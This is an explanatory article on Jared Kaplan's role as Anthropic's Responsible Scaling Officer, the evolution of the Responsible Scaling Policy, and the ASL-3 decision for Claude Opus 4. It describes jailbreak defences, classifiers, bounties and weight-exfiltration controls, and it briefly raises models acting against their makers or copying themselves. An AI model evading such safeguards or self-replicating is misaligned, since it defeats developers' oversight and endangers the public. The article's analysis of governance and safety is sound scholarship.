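# Jared Kaplan as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

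## What is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and how did Kaplan come to oversee it?

Jared Kaplan is a physicist and a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. On 15 October 2024 he also became its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a voluntary policy that sets out how Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities and protects against them. Other developers have since adopted similar policies, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts such frameworks among the foundations of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

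### The promise of 2023

The first version of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. The company was concerned that people might misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or that a model might act on its own against its makers' intentions.

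The policy is built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modeled on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous pathogens with stricter precautions. A chess program is at ASL-1 and needs no precautions. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. ASL-3 was for a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Each level came with rules for storing a model, mainly to prevent theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it), and separate rules for letting people use it.

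The policy became well known for a promise that followed from this scheme. Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The company left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before training any ASL-3 model.

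Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic measured danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a rival's equally dangerous model would not relax the requirements. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A year later, the company added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements while pressing the US government to regulate. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

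The 2023 policy also set how often Anthropic had to test its models. It required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train a model if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that they gave a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would then trigger the warning while still at least a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) below that level. Because better prompting, tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable without a large new training run, the company also promised to test every three months, even if effective compute had not grown fourfold.

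### The two thresholds of version 2.0

Kaplan took over on the day Anthropic replaced this document with version 2.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) uses "ASL" only for a set of safeguards, whereas the term had previously also described models. Stricter safeguards are now triggered by a Capability Threshold, a dangerous ability that the company specifies in advance, and version 2.0 has two such thresholds.

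One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. The policy compares what these people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model that crosses the threshold needs ASL-3 protections that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and ASL-3 security that makes it hard for criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers to steal its weights.

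The other threshold concerns AI that does AI research. A model crosses it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, multiplying 4.2 for additional computation, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements after training (the last an informal guess). It quantified the speed-up as two years of such progress in one year, which is 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold. A model that crossed the threshold would require at least ASL-3 security, and the company expected to need more. As an early marker, it would check whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

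Anthropic's staff had to make the case, in a Capability Report, that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold. The rule was demanding because a model could trigger ASL-3 without anyone having shown that it was dangerous.

Version 2.0 still included the promise to pause, but in a more graduated form. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that wasn't possible, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. The company expected to rarely need the harsher steps.

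Two bodies recur throughout the policy. The Board of Directors approves changes to it. In May 2026, according to Palazzolo (2026), a reporter at The Information, the directors were:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive
- Daniela Amodei, the president
- Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital
- Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent
- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis
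- Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft

Kaplan is not on the list. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body outside Anthropic's management whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic consults it on changes to the RSP. The Trust can also generally elect and remove a majority of the Board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing.

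According to the same filing, the seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the choice of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. As a founder, Kaplan therefore shares in control of the company, apart from his job.

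### From scaling laws to the Senate

Kaplan's scientific reputation rests on the observation that AI improves predictably with scale. NeuronFeed's short online profile, *Jared Kaplan*, describes him as an associate professor of physics and astronomy at Johns Hopkins University who joined OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). That paper showed that a language model's performance follows a power law in its size, its training data and the computation spent on it. Each tenfold increase in computation, for example, reduces the model's prediction error by about the same percentage. Kaplan and Anthropic's other co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021.

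The RSP relies on this research. It spaces safety tests by effective compute, which makes sense only if capability rises fairly smoothly with computation. The 2023 policy's definition of effective compute links to the scaling-laws paper.

Kaplan defended the policy in public well before he became responsible for it. On 6 December 2023 he submitted *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) to a US Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". He wrote that AI systems at the time posed no imminent concern, but that the trends justified serious preparation. He worried that systems may become hard to steer as they approach their designers' intelligence, and that rapid progress could upset employment and the balance of power within and between countries. He also defended building frontier models, arguing that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human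 level, so researchers need such systems to study them. He conceded that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety-minded work could itself hasten dangerous technology.

Kaplan told the senators that the RSP's ASL system implicitly required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its scaling outstripped its safety procedures. He presented the pause mainly as an incentive, because a company that wants to keep scaling must first solve the safety problem blocking it, and can use its existing models to do so. If all the leading laboratories adopted the same rule, competition would push them to solve safety problems, which he called a "race to the top". He also hoped that such policies would serve as a prototype for regulation.

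The incentive works only while the rule stays the same, because a company that can rewrite its own threshold has a second, and probably easier, way to resume scaling. The 2023 policy placed modest obstacles to rewriting. The Board had to approve any change after consulting the LTBT, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it.

### The handover of October 2024

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and then chief technology officer, was RSO for the policy's first year. Under the 2023 text, the RSO had a fairly narrow job, which was to ensure that the company executed its commitments and to report quarterly to the Board and the LTBT, noting any deficiencies. Version 2.0 enlarged the role considerably. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Kaplan as McCandlish's successor. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, and Anthropic gave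 no explicit reason for the change.

It did signal that the work had become too much for one executive to do alongside another job. In the same announcement, Anthropic opened a separate post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams involved in complying with the policy. The job advertisement, *Head of Responsible Scaling*, offered $345,000 to $475,000 a year to someone who would lead a multidisciplinary team in improving the RSP and putting it into practice. The listing came off the recruitment site Built In on 5 November 2024, three weeks after the announcement. It is unclear whom Anthropic hired.

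### Four shortfalls in the first year

On the day of the handover, Anthropic also published the results of its first review of its own compliance. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses. They occurred during McCandlish's year in the role, but Anthropic wrote the fixes into the policy that Kaplan inherited.

- The most recent round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic's explanation was that the extra days produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work.
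- Staff replaced the tests of autonomy that the 2023 policy had named as placeholders. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, this required a formal change to the policy, which the company had not made. Anthropic considered the new tests a stronger check on whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 stopped naming tests in advance, so the Board no longer had to approve them.
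- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Another is best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps systematically.
- In one domain, nobody had designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that existing methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Version 2.0 replaced the figure with a general duty to make informal forecasts.

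Anthropic's news post that day mentioned the late tests, the changed tests and the missing techniques, but not the buffer, which appears only in the longer list. The company found that each lapse posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

That verdict is easy to accept for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more troubling, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can only make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic said the techniques would probably have improved performance only slightly, but it published no figure. The buffer is the most fundamental of the four problems. Scaling laws forecast a model's average prediction error, not when it will become able to perform a particular dangerous task. In 2023 Anthropic had promised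 a safety margin that it did not know how to measure. It replied that abilities were still improving smoothly enough with scale for rough predictions to be adequate, but acknowledged that quantitative ones might become necessary later.

Anthropic also relaxed or removed the requirements it had missed on the deadline, the named tests and the buffer. Each change is defensible, and by disclosing its lapses Anthropic allowed outsiders to judge them. Still, Anthropic both wrote the rules and judged its own breaches. Version 2.0 partly addressed this concern by committing the company to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year.

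### Does Kaplan still hold the post?

As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether Kaplan is still RSO. Anthropic commits to maintaining the post in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, but the governance section describes the holder only as "a designated member of staff". On 4 December Kaplan published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article on how laboratories might jointly pace the development of frontier AI. Its byline gives his titles as co-founder and chief science officer. Anthropic used the same two titles when it appointed him RSO, so the omission of the third is little evidence that he has left the role. The NeuronFeed profile describes him as RSO since October 2024, but it is a secondary source and weak evidence for who holds the job today. None of this points to a successor.

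## What does the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and who can check him?

The RSO and the chief executive jointly decide whether a model is safe enough to train further and to release. The Board and the LTBT learn of these decisions, but the policy lets them block one in only a single case, which Anthropic added in 2026. Otherwise, the Board's main recourse is to replace the executives.

### Seven duties

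Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes the RSO responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the policy is well designed and works in practice. It lists seven duties. The 2023 policy gave the RSO only one of these outright (overseeing implementation) and an early form of another (reporting serious failures).

| Duty in version 2.0 (October 2024) | Under the 2023 policy | In version 3.4 (July 2026) |
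|---|---|---|
| Propose updates to the policy | No named proposer | Kept |
| Approve decisions to train or deploy models | Not an RSO task | Kept |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | Anthropic promised to check distributors' contracts but did not say who would | Kept |
| Oversee implementation, including adequate resources | The RSO's main task, with no mention of resources | Kept |
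| Receive and address reports of noncompliance | Anthropic promised a reporting channel but named no recipient | Kept, with other recipients as well |
| Promptly tell the Board about breaches that pose a material risk | The RSO had to report substantial failures | Now a duty of the company |
| Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies | Not mentioned | Kept |

The expansion ended the RSO's duty to report quarterly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 2.0 requires the RSO to update only the Board on noncompliance, although the Trust receives the reports on individual models.

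Where the policy's text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Either of them can therefore settle a disputed passage alone, in favor of a stricter or a looser reading. One of the first-year shortfalls, the replacement of the autonomy tests, depended on how such a passage was read. Version 3.4 keeps this power to interpret the policy but omits the aim of clarifying the text afterwards.

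The RSO can take two other steps on his own, both of which only add caution. He can order a full assessment of a model that would not otherwise need one. If an assessment finds that a model is just below a threshold, he can limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until ASL-3 measures are in place.

### A model's path through the 2024 procedure

When Anthropic is training a successor to a model it has already assessed in full, staff first check whether the successor is "notably more capable". It is if its effective compute has risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques have accumulated. Anthropic measures these improvements by time because it has no way to measure their effect. A successor with three times the effective compute after five months needs no further tests unless the RSO asks for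 them.

The policy says only that staff will make this check "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if staff check at five and a half months and not again until seven and a half, the full assessment starts late. The author accepted that Anthropic surely intended a maximum of six months, but wanted the policy to say so.

Once either trigger applies, staff have to show that the model is unlikely to reach a Capability Threshold, even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to it. This comprehensive assessment has four parts:

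- Staff map the likeliest routes from the model to a catastrophe, and argue that they have not overlooked a major one.
- They run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score does not come from a flaw in the test.
- They try to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. They use versions without safety training, because an attacker might steal the weights or get around the safeguards.
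- They forecast informally how much further training and better techniques will raise the scores before the next assessment.

Staff set out the results and their recommendations on deployment in the Capability Report. The chief executive and the RSO then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination". Anthropic aimed to reach this decision within about a month of the trigger.

Colleagues and outside experts comment on the report, but their comments ordinarily serve to improve later assessments. Anthropic expected to ask for comments before the decision only on high-stakes issues. If the chief executive and the RSO decide to deploy the model, they must first send their decision, the report and any feedback to the Board and the LTBT. The policy does not require either body's consent or set a minimum interval between notice and release. It also has no rule for a disagreement between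 the two executives, though the natural reading of a joint decision is that either can block a release.

If staff cannot make the case, the model needs ASL-3 safeguards, as happened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic notifies a US government body, and staff check that the model does not need ASL-4 safeguards. They also write a Safeguards Report to show that the protections work. For example, testers must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently extract information that makes them far more dangerous than other available tools would. The same two executives judge this report and must approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

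If the safeguards are not ready, the chief executive and the RSO decide whether interim measures are good enough, and share their plan with the Board and the LTBT. The policy sets no deadline for replacing interim measures with the full standard, so a model could in principle stay on sale indefinitely with only interim measures. If Anthropic has to withdraw the model, it offers one below the threshold until the protections are ready.

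The pause in training depends only on security against theft. It applies to any model with at least as much effective compute as the one that needs ASL-3 security. Training can resume once that security is in place, even if the protections against misuse are unfinished, presumably because the public cannot misuse an unreleased model. Anthropic also promised to develop procedures for a pause and run exercises for such incidents.

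### What changed by July 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 after concluding that it could not promise to meet the strictest standards if its rivals did not. Risk Reports replaced the Capability and Safeguards Reports. A Risk Report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the RSO still have the final say, but they now share a Risk Report with the Board and the LTBT "promptly" after approving it. In 2024 they had to notify both bodies before deploying a model. Anthropic can also release a model between Risk Reports. If that model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish an analysis of its risks, but it doesn't have to notify the two bodies separately.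 The policy does require Anthropic to brief the LTBT regularly on training, tests and safeguards.

Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but argue for going ahead because rivals' models make much of that risk unavoidable. If this argument about marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each gain a veto, because both must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The Trust's approval is the stronger check because its trustees have no financial stake in the company, while two of the Board's directors are Anthropic executives.

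The policy does not say who determines whether marginal risk played a major role in a decision. GovAI, describing version 3.0, gives a lower threshold, a decision "partly based" on marginal risk. In version 3.4, partial reliance only requires Anthropic to add material to the report, such as a comparison with competitors and an account of its efforts to promote regulation. Because the RSO can interpret the policy, he seems able to help decide whether the reliance was partial or major. If so, he helps decide whether the veto applies, even though he is one of the people under scrutiny.

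On 29 April 2026, the LTBT also gained the power to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor their organizations may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Together, the reviewers see the whole report with only legally necessary redactions, and they can publish criticism that contains no confidential information. If the LTBT doesn't request a review, one is mandatory only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the Board and the LTBT can each declare that the public version omits too much.

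METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the executives' conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of the models and give them more finely graded answers to choose from. The review appeared on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been in use for months. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of the August Risk Report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

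### How staff report a breach

Under version 2.0 of the RSP, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO. Anthropic promised to investigate and to protect staff who made reports from retaliation. A report about the RSO's own conduct would go to one or more members of the Board.

Anthropic published the detailed rules in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an early assessment by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, explains how the rules worked. Anonymous reports that staff filed through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, went to Kaplan, and reports about him went to the president, Daniela Amodei. As a director, she meets the RSP's requirement, but she is also Kaplan's co-founder and the chief executive's sister, so a cautious employee might not see her as independent.

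The policy was partial because it covered only breaches of the RSP, and the policies for other misconduct were unpublished. AIWI still credited Anthropic with being the second major AI company to publish its rules, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. AIWI had not yet judged the quality of the protections. It noted that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. That figure is weak evidence of how risky internal reporting is, since most whistleblowers start there, but it does show why it matters who receives the reports.

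Anthropic expanded the channels for reporting possible violations in February 2026 and published the new rules on 24 March. According to Anthropic's log of RSP updates, staff can now also ask informally whether something might be a violation. Version 3.4 gives them a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a Board member. The Board also receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. In 2024, the RSO had to update the Board regularly only on substantial cases and overall trends.

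However, staff have lost some access to the evidence. Until July 2026, everyone at Anthropic with regular clearance was entitled to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 guarantees that access to at least 200 employees and gives the rest minimally redacted copies. Anthropic said some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### Has an outsider checked Anthropic's compliance?

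Version 2.0 promised annual outside reviews, the first of which was due around October 2025, but it is unclear whether that review took place. Anthropic's log, last updated on 26 May 2026, includes the company's own review of its first year but no outside review. In December 2025, AIWI mentioned an "RSP review with METR" in which Anthropic had informally disclosed how much staff used the reporting system. That may have been the promised review, but AIWI did not describe its scope or findings.

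Anthropic never promised to publish the results, so it may have kept its commitment without the public knowing. That makes the commitment much less useful as a check on the RSO. Version 3.4 repeats it and still does not require publication. METR's published reviews of the Risk Reports do not replace a compliance review, because they assess whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk are sound. A compliance review would check things like whether the RSO notified the Board on time and whether Anthropic handled staff reports properly.

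### Rules or personal judgment?

When version 2.0 came out, critics on LessWrong objected that it had replaced tests fixed in advance with the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Kaplan. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* similarly argues that procedures matter more when the policy specifies less, and that the procedure here was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the RSO.

The 2023 policy only partly consisted of fixed tests. Anthropic had set a numerical threshold for autonomy, a 50% success rate on a group of tasks, but was still developing its tests for biological weapons. If a test produced a warning, staff could decide that the test was too conservative and design another, but they had to add the new test to the policy, with the Board's approval, before training continued. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the RSO could accept a more lenient test without asking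 the Board.

Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one. The old autonomy tests support the case for flexibility. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that Anthropic had used only five tasks to represent a much larger group. Suppose a model would succeed at half of the larger group, and its results on the five tasks are independent. It would then have an even chance of passing two or fewer (16 of the 32 possible outcomes) and appearing to be below the threshold.

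This is a good reason to let staff change the tests, but it does not explain why the Board should only be told of the result. One commenter guessed that Anthropic thought the LTBT would know too little or act too slowly, but the company gave no explanation in the policy.

Version 2.0 limits the discretion of the chief executive and the RSO in one respect, since they can clear a model only after staff have made the case for it. This could be read as giving them mainly the power to reject a case. But they also decide whether the case is good enough, they outrank the staff who write it, and the policy does not require the testing teams to endorse it.

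The post proposed strong outside auditing as a remedy. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could yet do the job, and called such an audit "a fabricated option". A METR staff member disagreed, writing that METR had limited capacity but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger constraint. METR's reviews in 2026 suggest that outside scrutiny was more feasible than the employee thought, at least after Anthropic shared its reports.

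The decisions have come to depend more on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the rewritten policy. Anthropic now says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. In saying so, the company largely concedes the critics' point about who should judge, but it presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and has not given outsiders that power over its own releases.

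Critics have paid less attention to Kaplan's other job as chief science officer. The closest published criticism is a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* about the RSO's independence. The commenter argued that the checks are insufficient if the chief executive or the Board appoints the RSO, and that the RSO should have something like a three-year contract that Anthropic can neither renew nor terminate. The policy does not say who appoints the RSO or how long the term lasts. A fixed term would protect an RSO who feared dismissal, but it would do less about Kaplan's stake in the company, which he would keep as a co-founder after leaving the role. His seniority also helps, because a junior compliance officer would find it harder to secure staff for safety work or to refuse a release that the chief executive wanted.

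## Why did Claude Opus 4 get stricter safeguards, and how did Kaplan explain it?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The policy required these protections because Anthropic could not show that the model was safe without them. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

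### How Anthropic reached the decision

Anthropic began preparing stricter safeguards after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had judged that model to be far enough below the CBRN weapons threshold, but had seen some improvement on biological tests. It decided to give its next frontier model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, explains that the company wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults.

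After the tests, staff could not make the case that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, so the policy required the upgrade. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) anticipates, in a footnote, a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk. Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, acknowledges the requirement but also says the policy "allows" this step.

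Kaplan made the decision jointly with Dario Amodei and explained it in an interview for Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In line with the rule, he said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He was concerned that the model could help a novice such as Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. When that was unclear, Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution". If further testing cleared the model, the company could return it to ASL-2.

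Kaplan also said that a person could try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The published evidence only partly supports that remark.

### What the tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the tests of both new models and explains that most were "rule-out" tests. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that it has that ability. "Rule-in" tests set a higher bar and usually need trials with people, so they are harder to run. One internal team ran the tests and a second team criticized its report. Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different stages of training and gave the decision-makers every version's scores.

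The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measured how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Uplift is the ratio of a group's average score to the control group's. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points.

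| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable risk up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× |
| First long virology task | 0.55 | 0.83 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 |
| Second long virology task | 0.635 | 0.72 | Same |
| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Concern from 27 of 33 |

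Opus 4 technically passed the uplift trial, because 2.53 is below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. That was a sensible reading. With the control group at 25%, an average of 70% would have reached the threshold, and Opus 4 was only seven points short, well within the margin.

The upper threshold of 5× was less useful because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible gap was 75. With a control group this strong, the trial could help clear a model but could not show that one had crossed the upper threshold.

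Other results were mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Several outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. But every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors. Opus 4 also did no better than Sonnet 4 on the knowledge questions, and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable. The company also cautioned that writing a plan is a weak substitute for carrying it out, which requires materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

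Kaplan told TIME that people using Opus 4 performed significantly better than those using Google or earlier models. The trial supports this, but it does not show that a novice could make a pandemic virus. His remark about modeling probably refers to the probabilistic model Anthropic uses to translate test results into real-world risk. Anthropic did not publish that model in the system card, so readers could not check his most alarming claim.

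The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. On the two virology tasks, it scored above the threshold for ruling out danger, in a middle range where Anthropic's own method called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the scores were below the higher threshold for ruling danger in, but its policy required evidence that ruled danger out. Its better evidence was the low uplift and Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less capable than Opus 4. However, the uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome. It later gave blurred thresholds as one reason for rewriting the policy.

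### What the safeguards were meant to stop

Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic wanted its protections to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. It was not trying to block every misuse involving biological weapons that might kill people without causing a pandemic. A broader filter would also block more legitimate questions and make Claude less useful than its rivals.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses into three categories (prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible) and had a model write examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only the biological part of the CBRN threshold. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its routine refusal tests with the safeguards on, the safeguards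 blocked every harmful answer. Those prompts were single, direct requests, so the result is weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

Such an attacker would use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. It reasoned that building a weapon takes many difficult steps, so a malicious novice would need help repeatedly, and that one leaked fact would add little to what is already available online.

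Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks anyway. It also ran slower, more thorough checks on past conversations, paid outside firms to watch for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and offered a bounty to researchers who reported universal ones. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a jailbreak. By the time of the TIME interview, one researcher had received $25,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had fixed. Kaplan said the company also removed users who persistently tried to jailbreak Claude.

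The security measures protected the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls. Employees who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A more unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. As a hypothetical example, if the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take over 11 days, which would give Anthropic time to notice. About 5.2% of staff worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% that Anthropic expected in its policy.

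These measures were designed to protect against non-state attackers, including corporate spies. Anthropic judged that it was still vulnerable to nation states that targeted it specifically, and aimed to be able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4. The policy also did not require protection against about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

"I don't want to claim that it's perfect in any way," Kaplan said of the safeguards, though he said Anthropic had made jailbreaking "very, very difficult". He also acknowledged that the stakes were high, since most other dangerous things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. A defense that stops nearly everyone may therefore still leave a serious risk, and Anthropic did not publish an estimate of that risk.

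### The dropped promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI and capitalism newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had abandoned its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, but its policy did not set out what ASL-4 required.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing a threshold.

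Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release. It explained in the policy's changelog that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its public updates page, Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. Obsolete later corrected its article to say that a linked document comparing the two versions did discuss the change.

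With Opus 4, Anthropic therefore did not breach a rule that was still in force. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested that perhaps Anthropic had not technically broken even the original promise, because it had only treated Opus 4 *as if* it had reached ASL-3. This argument is weak, because the burden of proof is meant to make a model in this position count as over the threshold.

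The practical effect on Opus 4 was probably small. The policy did describe the next biological threshold, which a model would cross if it could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approach the capabilities of a world-class state weapons program. Anthropic's tests found Opus 4 far below that threshold and roughly level with Sonnet 3.7. But Anthropic described its work on the threat as preliminary, and one of the tests had no clear passing score. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define tests in advance, which would have made its conclusion about Opus 4 easier to check.

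Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 explanation of the rewritten policy, describes this history more gently. The company writes that it "intentionally left" ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined and "hoped" to develop them later, although in 2023 it had made a commitment with a deadline.

### The insiders whom version 2.2 left out

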